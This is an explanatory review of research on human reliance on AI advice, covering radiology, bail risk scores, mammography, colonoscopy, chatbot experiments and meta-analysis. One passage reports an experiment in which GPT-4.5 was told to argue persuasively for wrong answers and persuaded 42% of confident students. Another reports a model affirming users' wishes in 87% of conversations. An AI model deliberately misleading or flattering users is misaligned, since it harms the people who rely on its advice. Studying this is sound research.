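In most experiments on AI advice, online workers or students judge cases, and their decisions don't affect anyone. Radiologists, judges and other professionals work under different conditions, which researchers study in three ways. They ask professionals to judge past cases, randomly choose which of the cases they handle at work come with AI advice, or compare an institution's results before and after it introduced an AI. Studying decisions made in practice is more realistic, but researchers have less control and often can't find out which decisions were right.

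### How professional work differs from a laboratory task

Professionals often have information the AI lacks. An AI that reads chest X-rays may see only the image, while the radiologist also has laboratory results and a note from the doctor who ordered the X-ray. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cloudy patch that could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is a likely cause if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. When participants in a laboratory experiment see only the facts the AI has used, they have less to add to its advice.

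Professionals are also responsible for the outcomes of their decisions. A judge may be criticized for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime. The judge might follow a risk score because it offers some protection, or ignore it because they will be blamed anyway. Professionals can also have little time to decide. During an AI-assisted colonoscopy, the system marks possible growths on live video, and the endoscopist (the doctor doing the examination) has to respond while moving the camera through the bowel.

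Serious conditions are often rare, and the rarer a condition is, the less likely an AI's flag for it is to be right. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists read hundreds of screening images a week, most of which show no sign of breast cancer. A radiologist who has learned to dismiss most flags may therefore be acting sensibly at work, but the same habit would look like under-reliance in an experiment where half the images showed cancer.

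Professionals may use the same system for years. They have time to learn where it fails, but they may also lose the habit of searching carefully without it.

### Radiologists reading past cases

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, the X-ray with the clinical history, and all three together. They estimated the probability that each medical condition was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

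Radiologists are expensive to recruit, so the researchers compared each one's results across the four conditions. They used three procedures because each has a different weakness.

| Radiologists | Procedure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 patients, with 15 in each condition and no repeats | No one reads the same case with and without the AI |
| 33 | The same 60 patients in every condition, over four sessions at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a case |
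| 35 | 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it | The effect of the AI can't be separated from that of a second look |

The researchers found no evidence that the order of the conditions affected the quality of the diagnoses.

The researchers also needed a ground truth. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and hospitals mostly run further tests on patients whose X-rays already looked suspicious. They therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to read every case with its clinical history, and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with this panel. Having the clinical history may have raised radiologists' measured accuracy partly because the panel had read the same history.

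The AI matched the panel better than 78% of the radiologists did. Its advice moved the radiologists' probabilities toward its own, reducing the average gap by 18.3%, but did not improve their average accuracy. The clinical history did improve their accuracy, reducing the average distance from the panel's answer by 4.0%. Although the AI's advice had no average effect on accuracy, it helped in some cases and hurt in others. It improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate.

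Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1, and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The researchers found that radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own, so that *b* was smaller than *d*, which is called automation neglect. Radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image, which is called signal dependence neglect.

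Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then makes a prediction that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If this evidence were independent of what she saw, the odds would rise to 4 to 4, or 50%. But the AI has detected the same shadow, so suppose its prediction should raise her odds by a factor of only 1.5. The correct odds are then 1.5 to 4, or 27%. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap and gives the AI half weight (*b* = 0.5) multiplies the odds by √4 = 2 and arrives at 33%, and trusting the AI more would move her even further from 27%. If she orders more tests whenever the chance exceeds 30%, the advice leads her to order tests that the correct estimate doesn't justify.

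The researchers had described the AI's performance and shown the radiologists 50 examples of its output. They leave open whether the radiologists' mistakes came from poor reasoning or from a wrong idea of how the AI works. Hullman and colleagues want experiments to be able to distinguish between these two causes.

The experiment was fairly close to ordinary remote work. Most participants came from companies that read X-rays for US healthcare providers, and they did about as well as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients. The researchers offered a random subset of participants the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference. However, participants had no explicit time limit, and they knew that these were past patients whose treatment didn't depend on their answers.

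Given how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and only a few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Berger and colleagues also found advantages in keeping human and AI judgments separate, but their rule combines the two in every case.

### The selective-labels problem

Researchers running a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, couldn't know what an arrested person would have done if a judge had released them. A panel of specialists can't supply this information as it can a missing diagnosis. At a first hearing, a judge there decides whether to release someone on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk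 that a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these scores with other information to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis, describes the trial as the first field experiment of its kind.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the trial to ask whether the PSA improved the judge's decisions. They count a signature bond as a mistake if the person then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have done neither on a signature bond.

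Researchers can count mistaken releases because they can see how people on signature bonds behave, but they can't count cases of unnecessary bail because they can't see how people given bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decisions under study determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Leaving out the bail cases doesn't solve it, since a judge who released only the three safest people in every hundred might appear to make no mistakes.

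Random assignment partly solves this problem. In this invented example, each group has 100 people, and the only outcome is whether each person commits a new crime.

| Judge's decision and outcome | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 60 | 63 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 15 | 12 |
| Cash bail, behaviour on a signature bond unknown | 25 | 25 |

Let *N* be the number of people in each group who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment should make it about the same in both groups. Without the PSA, the judge gave signature bonds to 60 of these people, so *N* − 60 received unnecessary bail. With the PSA, *N* − 63 did. The PSA therefore prevented three cases of unnecessary bail. It also reduced mistaken releases from 15 to 12, so it prevented six mistakes in total. The total number of mistakes could be anywhere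 from 18 to 40 without the PSA and from 12 to 34 with it, but the difference is six for any value of *N*.

This calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally harmful, but people may disagree about that. If ℓ is the harm of unnecessary bail relative to that of a mistaken release, then

change in harm = change in mistaken releases + ℓ × change in unnecessary bail

If the PSA had prevented three mistaken releases but caused five more cases of unnecessary bail, it would be an improvement only for ℓ below 0.6.

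Besides random assignment, the method requires that showing the judge the PSA affect the arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so that person must not know whether the judge saw it. A judge who mentions a high score in court could violate this assumption. The PSA in one case must also not influence the judge's decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible. But a judge who has seen many PSAs may learn which facts raise the score and use this in cases without one, which would make the measured effect too small.

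The definition of a mistake is also narrow. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if they would also commit one under cash bail. Researchers can separate the crimes cash bail would prevent from those it wouldn't, but only by making stronger assumptions.

### What the risk score changed in court

The PSA recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, and seeing the recommendation changed the judge's decisions only slightly.

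| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. The trial had about 950 cases in each group, which may have been too few to detect a small improvement.

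They also estimated what would have happened if the PSA had made the decisions alone, which it never did in the trial. When the judge chose a signature bond although the PSA recommended bail, the person's later behaviour shows whether the judge's decision was right. When the judge imposed bail against the PSA's recommendation, the data don't show how the person would have behaved without it, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results for the PSA that were consistent with the data. Even at its best, the PSA alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge in the analyses of missed court dates and new violent crime. It tended to recommend bail for more people who would have behaved well without it.

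The judge may therefore have been right to overrule the PSA so often. A researcher who measured only agreement could have called the same behaviour algorithm aversion. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge, but that result dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

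### AI-supported mammography screening

Breast screening also has a selective-labels problem, because women whose mammograms look normal don't usually have a biopsy. Researchers can partly solve this by waiting, because some missed cancers appear before the next screening or within two years. Doctors call these interval cancers.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates.

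| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI support raised the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The estimated ratio of the rate with AI support to the rate without it was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The whole range is below 1.20, so AI support met the trial's standard. The range also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

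The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms would also raise sensitivity, but that is probably not the main explanation, because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

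Even a very large trial can be inconclusive when the condition is rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in a trial, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In the AI group, the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read those scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers in the images. The groups therefore differed in the number of readers, in what the readers knew about each woman's risk, and in the help they received. The trial is strong evidence for this way of organising screening, which also reduced the reading workload by 44%. It can't show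 how far radiologists relied on the AI, or whether the AI's help would have improved standard reading by two radiologists.

### Detection without AI after months of using it

An AI can improve people's decisions while they use it but weaken their ability to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

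The researchers compared 795 examinations from the roughly three months before the AI arrived with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a plausible range for the decline of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Other changes could have contributed to the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They did almost twice as many examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the patients and the workload may both have differed. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' sex and age group, but they didn't know the reason for the examination in more than a third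 of cases. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest declines, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

On days with the AI, the detection rate was 25.3%. Comparing only the days with and without AI would therefore have shown a gain of 2.9 points. But detection with the AI was 3.1 points lower than in the period before it was introduced, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. One explanation is that the endoscopists had become less skilled and the AI only partly made up for it. Another is that a change in patients or workload lowered detection on both kinds of day. If the first explanation is right, unaided work by people who regularly use an AI is a poor baseline, and some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI.

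In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period with AI. They analysed 5,013 examinations and counted those that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure differs from the Polish one, so the levels in the table below aren't comparable between countries.

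| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists detected significantly more while using the AI, but the experienced ones did not. Neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. The inexperienced group's unaided rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise largely disappears once the analysis accounts for who performed each examination. Three endoscopists with relatively low rates did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period, so that period's average mostly reflects the others' higher rates.

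All the Norwegian endoscopists went through the periods in the same order, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effects of AI from those of time and practice. The experienced group's result is also compatible with a modest decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study at one centre that had AI in half of its examination units, likewise found no decline in unaided detection between 2021 and 2023.

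The evidence for a loss of skill is therefore mixed. A lower detection rate could also have more than one cause. The Polish endoscopists may have become less able to recognise adenomas, or may have searched less carefully on days when the AI was off. Retraining might help with the first problem but not the second. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which researchers would vary the order of periods with and without AI.

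### How far results from lay participants apply to professionals

Some laboratory findings seem to carry over to professionals. The radiologists moved toward the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight, as people usually do with advice. The judge also changed few decisions. Applying the formula of Berger and colleagues to the trial's overall agreement rates gives an estimated adoption of (75.5 − 69.9) / (100 − 69.9), or about 19%. That is close to their estimate for wrong advice and well below their estimate for right advice. The comparison is rough because the trial's figure combines right and wrong advice and reflects only the net change in agreement.

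The radiologists also had trouble using information about the AI's uncertainty. They saw its probabilities but did worse when it was unsure. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, a confidence score seems to have helped the online workers. The different result may not be due to expertise alone, because those workers received feedback and were about as accurate as the AI, while most of the radiologists were less accurate than theirs.

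The size of the benefit from AI probably generalizes less well to professionals. In Norway, only the inexperienced endoscopists clearly benefited from AI, and even they had performed at least 100 colonoscopies. This supports the concern that experiments with novices exaggerate how much AI improves human performance. Rewards may also affect professionals less. Bonuses reduced over-reliance among the online workers who solved mazes but made no significant difference to the radiologists, who may already have been trying hard.

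None of these studies gave the same cases, AI and procedure to both professionals and lay people, so a difference between radiologists reading X-rays and online workers reading beer reviews could come from the task as easily as from expertise. The field studies also didn't record people's answers before they saw the advice, so they can't show which individual decisions the advice changed.

None of them varied accountability either, although it is one of the clearest differences between a workplace and a laboratory. A hospital could test its effect by randomly choosing which radiologists have to explain to a senior colleague why they overruled the AI. If those radiologists followed more wrong advice than the others, the hospital would know that its review procedure was contributing to overreliance.

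## Experiments with conversational AI

Researchers who test chatbots built on large language models can still randomly decide who gets to use one, but they no longer control the advice, because it depends on the questions each person writes. In contrast, a risk score shown to a judge is the same whoever the judge is.

### What a conversation changes

In a conversation with an AI, one person may describe a problem fully and get good advice, while another leaves out the main fact and gets bad advice. People who write better questions may make better decisions even without good advice, so researchers can't measure the effect of good advice by comparing those who received it with those who didn't.

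A conversation may also contain no recommendation to follow or reject. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a basic chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. Google's health app offered the study to 5,960 American adults. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about equally safe, and the agents' users more often felt prepared, but these outcomes do not measure reliance.

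The advice also arrives over several turns, during which people may reveal what they already think. The model can then adjust its advice to their opinion, so their first answer can influence the advice as well as their final decision.

### Members of the public assessing symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They collected their data between August and October 2024 using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all since surpassed by newer models.

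The 1,298 UK participants read scenarios such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each used one of the models. The control group could use whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and health websites, so its results don't show how people do without any help.

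| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition during the chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants given a chatbot named a relevant condition in no more than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in no more than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot group.

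The logs show that information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they received the whole scenario, partly because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Second, even when a relevant condition came up, participants named one in at most about half of the cases.

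This second loss resembles under-reliance, but to follow the good advice, participants first had to recognise it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

In one pair of conversations, two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. When participants write their own questions, it is hard to tell whether the advice differs because the model is inconsistent or because someone left out a symptom.

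The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and participants named 1.33 conditions on average. A model that listed more conditions would have had more chances to be right. Participants also received a flat £2.25 and had no symptoms of their own, so they had less reason than a patient to keep asking questions.

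### Doctors diagnosing written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, studied 50 American physicians in November and December 2023. Each had an hour for up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus along with their usual resources, and the other half had only their usual resources. For each case, the physicians gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The scores measure the quality of the physicians' reasoning, but not which of the chatbot's suggestions they accepted.

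The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The 92% figure comes from only three runs through the cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used a language model at most once before. The gap between 76% and 92% therefore includes a difference in prompting skill. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might help, but as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial did not test any explanation for the gap. The saved transcripts confirmed that physicians had used the chatbot, but not whether they had relied on it.

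Later trials changed the task or the chatbot. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five cases. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (plausible range 2.7 to 10.2), and they spent about two minutes longer on each case. Some of the gain could come from the extra time. The review warns that the two trials differ in task, information and scoring, so they don't show that chatbots are generally better for treatment than for diagnosis.

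*From Tool to Teammate* kept diagnosis as the task but replaced the ordinary chatbot with a version of GPT-4 that had instructions for working with a physician. The result therefore depends less on physicians' skill at prompting, but it comes from one particular workflow and may not apply well to physicians who use an ordinary chatbot.

### A donation decision after a live chat

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, a 2026 experiment, used a newer model, GPT-5.5. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest received no advice. The average donation was £25.80 in the GPT-5.5 group, £28.30 in the human-advice group and £30.40 in the no-advice group, and the differences were not significant. The two advice groups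 stated a preference before the chat, while the no-advice group decided only once, so comparisons with that group cannot separate the effect of advice from the effect of giving a first answer.

There is no right amount to donate, so the experiment can't measure over-reliance. Even weight of advice is hard to apply, because GPT-5.5 suggested an amount in only 63.9% of conversations.

The model's tendency to agree with people also makes them look more reliant on its advice. Suppose someone plans to give £20 and ends up giving £25. If the model suggested £37, the weight is 5/17, or about 0.29. If it suggested £25 because the person had mentioned £20, the weight is 1, even though the donor moved by £5 both times. This is a realistic concern, since GPT-5.5 affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

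A weakness of the comparison with human advisers is that only 64% of the people who chatted with a human believed they had. The main results were the same among those who believed it.

### Ways to regain control

Researchers can write the whole conversation in advance. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about health chatbots, participants clicked "Send" to submit a question already on the screen, and a prepared answer appeared as if being typed. Everyone saw the same conversation, so the researchers could attribute differences between groups to the warnings. But participants never had to describe a problem themselves, the step at which many of the conversations in Bean and colleagues' study went wrong.

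A less strict option is to fix only the first message. Every conversation then starts from the same facts but will soon diverge. Researchers still cannot see what people would have left out of their own first message.

A comparison group can also read a fixed AI response instead of having a conversation. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice for someone facing a dilemma. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The others first read one fixed response, which the researchers had compiled from all three models' answers, in the same interface. Because both groups received AI-written material, this design isolates the effect of conversation better than a comparison with a group that had no AI.

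To study over-reliance, researchers need enough wrong advice, which a good model may rarely give. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* solved this by instructing GPT-4.5 to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, to questions with two options. With one assigned answer per conversation, the usual reliance measures work again. In the first conversations of its first two experiments, participants who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Relative AI reliance was therefore 84% and relative self-reliance was 43%. The two add up to 127%, which is above 100%, so participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

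Its third experiment ended with a question that each of the 420 students had answered correctly and with high confidence. The model then argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 42% of those who conversed with it, while a one-line hint with the same wrong answer persuaded 17%. Because the hint gave no reasons, the gap combines the effect of the arguments with that of the conversation. A fixed written argument, like the response in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, would have helped to separate these two effects.

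Planted errors may also mislead people more than ordinary ones do. The experiment shows how far GPT-4.5 can mislead people when it is told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to state falsehoods. A chatbot that makes an unintended mistake may express doubt or correct itself when questioned.

Other researchers let participants talk freely with the AI and analyse the transcripts afterward. Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the conditions mentioned in every conversation, then checked which matched the doctors' list. This method can show whether a correct suggestion appeared and whether the participant's answer included a correct condition. Like a plain agreement rate, it can't show that the suggestion caused the answer.

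*Deflecting the Value Compass* partly addresses this problem by comparing each person's written advice with their own conversation and with someone else's, both held with the same model about the same dilemma. If the advice more closely resembles their own conversation, the shared topic can't fully explain the resemblance. But the person could have influenced the model instead, since a model may repeat ideas that the person brought up first.

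Coding also introduces errors. In the donation study, Claude Sonnet 5 coded all the conversations and a research assistant independently coded 10% of them. The researchers dropped five items on which the two agreed too little, which made the remaining codes more reliable. But subtle influence is probably harder to code consistently than the presence of a fact, so dropping items with low agreement may remove what researchers most want to measure.

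### Testing the model without people

Testing a model alone is much cheaper. For example, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases to examine how features such as a patient's race or barriers to care affected the advice. Researchers can change one detail at a time in such a test, which is nearly impossible in free conversation. But they write the case descriptions themselves, and nobody has to act on the answers.

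Bean and colleagues checked whether a model's score on medical exam questions predicted how well people did when using it. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions as the study's scenarios. The models' scores were largely unrelated to their users' results. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

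The donation study found a similar mismatch in a task without right answers. When the researchers had GPT-5.5 make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Testing the model alone would therefore have suggested that it would push people toward giving everything away. The researchers think it adapted to the people it was talking to.

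A model that outperforms its users can still help them greatly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, although the models alone often did better still. These participants could consult several models and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices were unlikely to answer the expert questions from a web search, whereas Bean and colleagues' control group could look up common symptoms on a health website. The benefit of a chatbot therefore depends heavily on what the control group can do without it.

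### Simulated users

Some researchers have a second language model play the user so that they can collect whole conversations without recruiting anyone. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, well above the rates for real participants.

The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard, so correcting for a constant bias would not be enough. The researchers simulated each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario ten times. In 26 of them, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten were wrong, while real people varied. Simulated scores predicted real ones only weakly for the course of action and not at all for the conditions.

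Research on customer service finds similar problems, though it measures whether an AI agent completes a request rather than whether a person follows advice. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users gave all the necessary information at the start and never became really frustrated.

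In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate with simulated users can be either lower or higher than its rate with real people. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and chose 18 shopping tasks on which its success rate with simulated users ranged from 0% to 100%. The average was 50% by design, fairly close to the 45.2% that the agent achieved with American participants. But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated users was 60%.

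The way the researchers selected the tasks may explain part of the first gap. They ran each task only five times, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five. Chance less easily explains why the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that testing with a single simulated user would hide. Results also depended on which model played the user, with success ranging from 67.0% to 75.9% on the full set of tasks.

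More realistic simulation may be possible. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a model that was trained on the human side of real chats and writes more lifelike messages than a model told to play a user. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that models could predict some biased patterns in people's choices, though its results were mixed. Simulated users may therefore help find faults in an experiment before people take part, but they may not make decisions as people do, even if their messages are lifelike.

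### When the model changes

Chatbot experiments are harder to repeat than the calorie experiments, which researchers can run with the same foods decades later, because a company can withdraw a chatbot within months. OpenAI has retired GPT-4.5, so nobody can repeat the planted-error conversations with the same model. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, but Anthropic had retired it. Models can also change during a study. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the biology experiment, and the researchers added it to the tools participants could use. Only 11% used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

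Even versions with similar names can give different advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to divide a pension among the same 11 products, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios. The study used fixed recommendations in a two-stage design, so the researchers could treat the version as a condition and compare people's responses. In a free conversation, a change of version could alter the advice without anyone noticing.

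Researchers can record a chatbot's version, settings and instructions, and publish the transcripts. Others can then recode the conversations, but once the model is withdrawn they can't test how it would answer a new participant. Models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3, are easier to preserve. A team testing a new chatbot could give one group an archived model from an earlier study. If that group's results matched the earlier ones, a different result with the new chatbot would more likely be due to the model than to changes in the participants or in how people use chatbots.

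## Meta-analyses and the comparison of results across studies

AI advice helped more in some of the experiments described so far than in others. In a meta-analysis, researchers convert the results of many studies to a common scale and average them, giving more weight to the more precise results. They can also compare groups of studies to see which conditions are associated with better results. Both steps require the results to measure roughly the same thing in every study, which is often doubtful for experiments on AI advice.

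### People, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. A paper qualified only if it reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, and gave enough information to work out how widely participants' scores varied. The initial search produced 5,126 papers, and 74 qualified. Many of their 106 experiments had several conditions or measures, so the researchers could calculate 370 effect sizes.

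An effect size here is the difference in performance between people with the AI and a baseline, in a standard unit called Hedges' g. A positive value means that people with the AI did better.

| Baseline | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The better of people alone and AI alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
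| The worse of people alone and AI alone | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, the experiments therefore found augmentation without synergy. People with an AI usually performed somewhere between people alone and the AI alone. Readers sometimes take the first row to mean that the combination did worse than both, but the other rows rule this out.

The synergy baseline is also demanding because Vaccaro and colleagues chose it after seeing the results. For each comparison, they used whichever had done better, the people alone or the AI alone. An organisation that has to choose between its staff and an AI before it has such results will sometimes choose the wrong one. When the baseline was always the AI alone, people with the AI did slightly better on average, though the difference could be due to chance. When people and the AI are about equally good, the higher score may only be due to luck, which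 makes the synergy baseline a little too high.

### How Hedges' g depends on the spread of scores

Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores, divided by a standard deviation:

g = J × (average with AI − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores are spread around their average. J is a correction for small samples, about 0.98 when each group has 20 people. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because g has no units, researchers can average results about X-rays with results about house prices.

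However, the same gain or loss can produce very different values of g, depending on how much scores vary. Suppose people with an AI score 3 percentage points lower than the AI alone. If the standard deviation is 6 points, g is −0.5, and if it is 15 points, g is −0.2. Scores may vary less among radiologists with similar training than among online workers, some of whom aren't trying. The radiologists' result will then look larger even if the difference in percentage points is the same.

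The spread also depends on how many cases each participant judges. Luck has a large effect on a participant's score over 15 cases and very little over 500. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that their experiments covered about this range. In the invented example below, participants with an AI are 77% accurate on average, three points below the AI alone. Their true abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points.

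| Cases per participant | Standard deviation of scores | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12.0 points | −0.25 |
| 100 | 6.5 points | −0.46 |
| 500 | 5.3 points | −0.56 |

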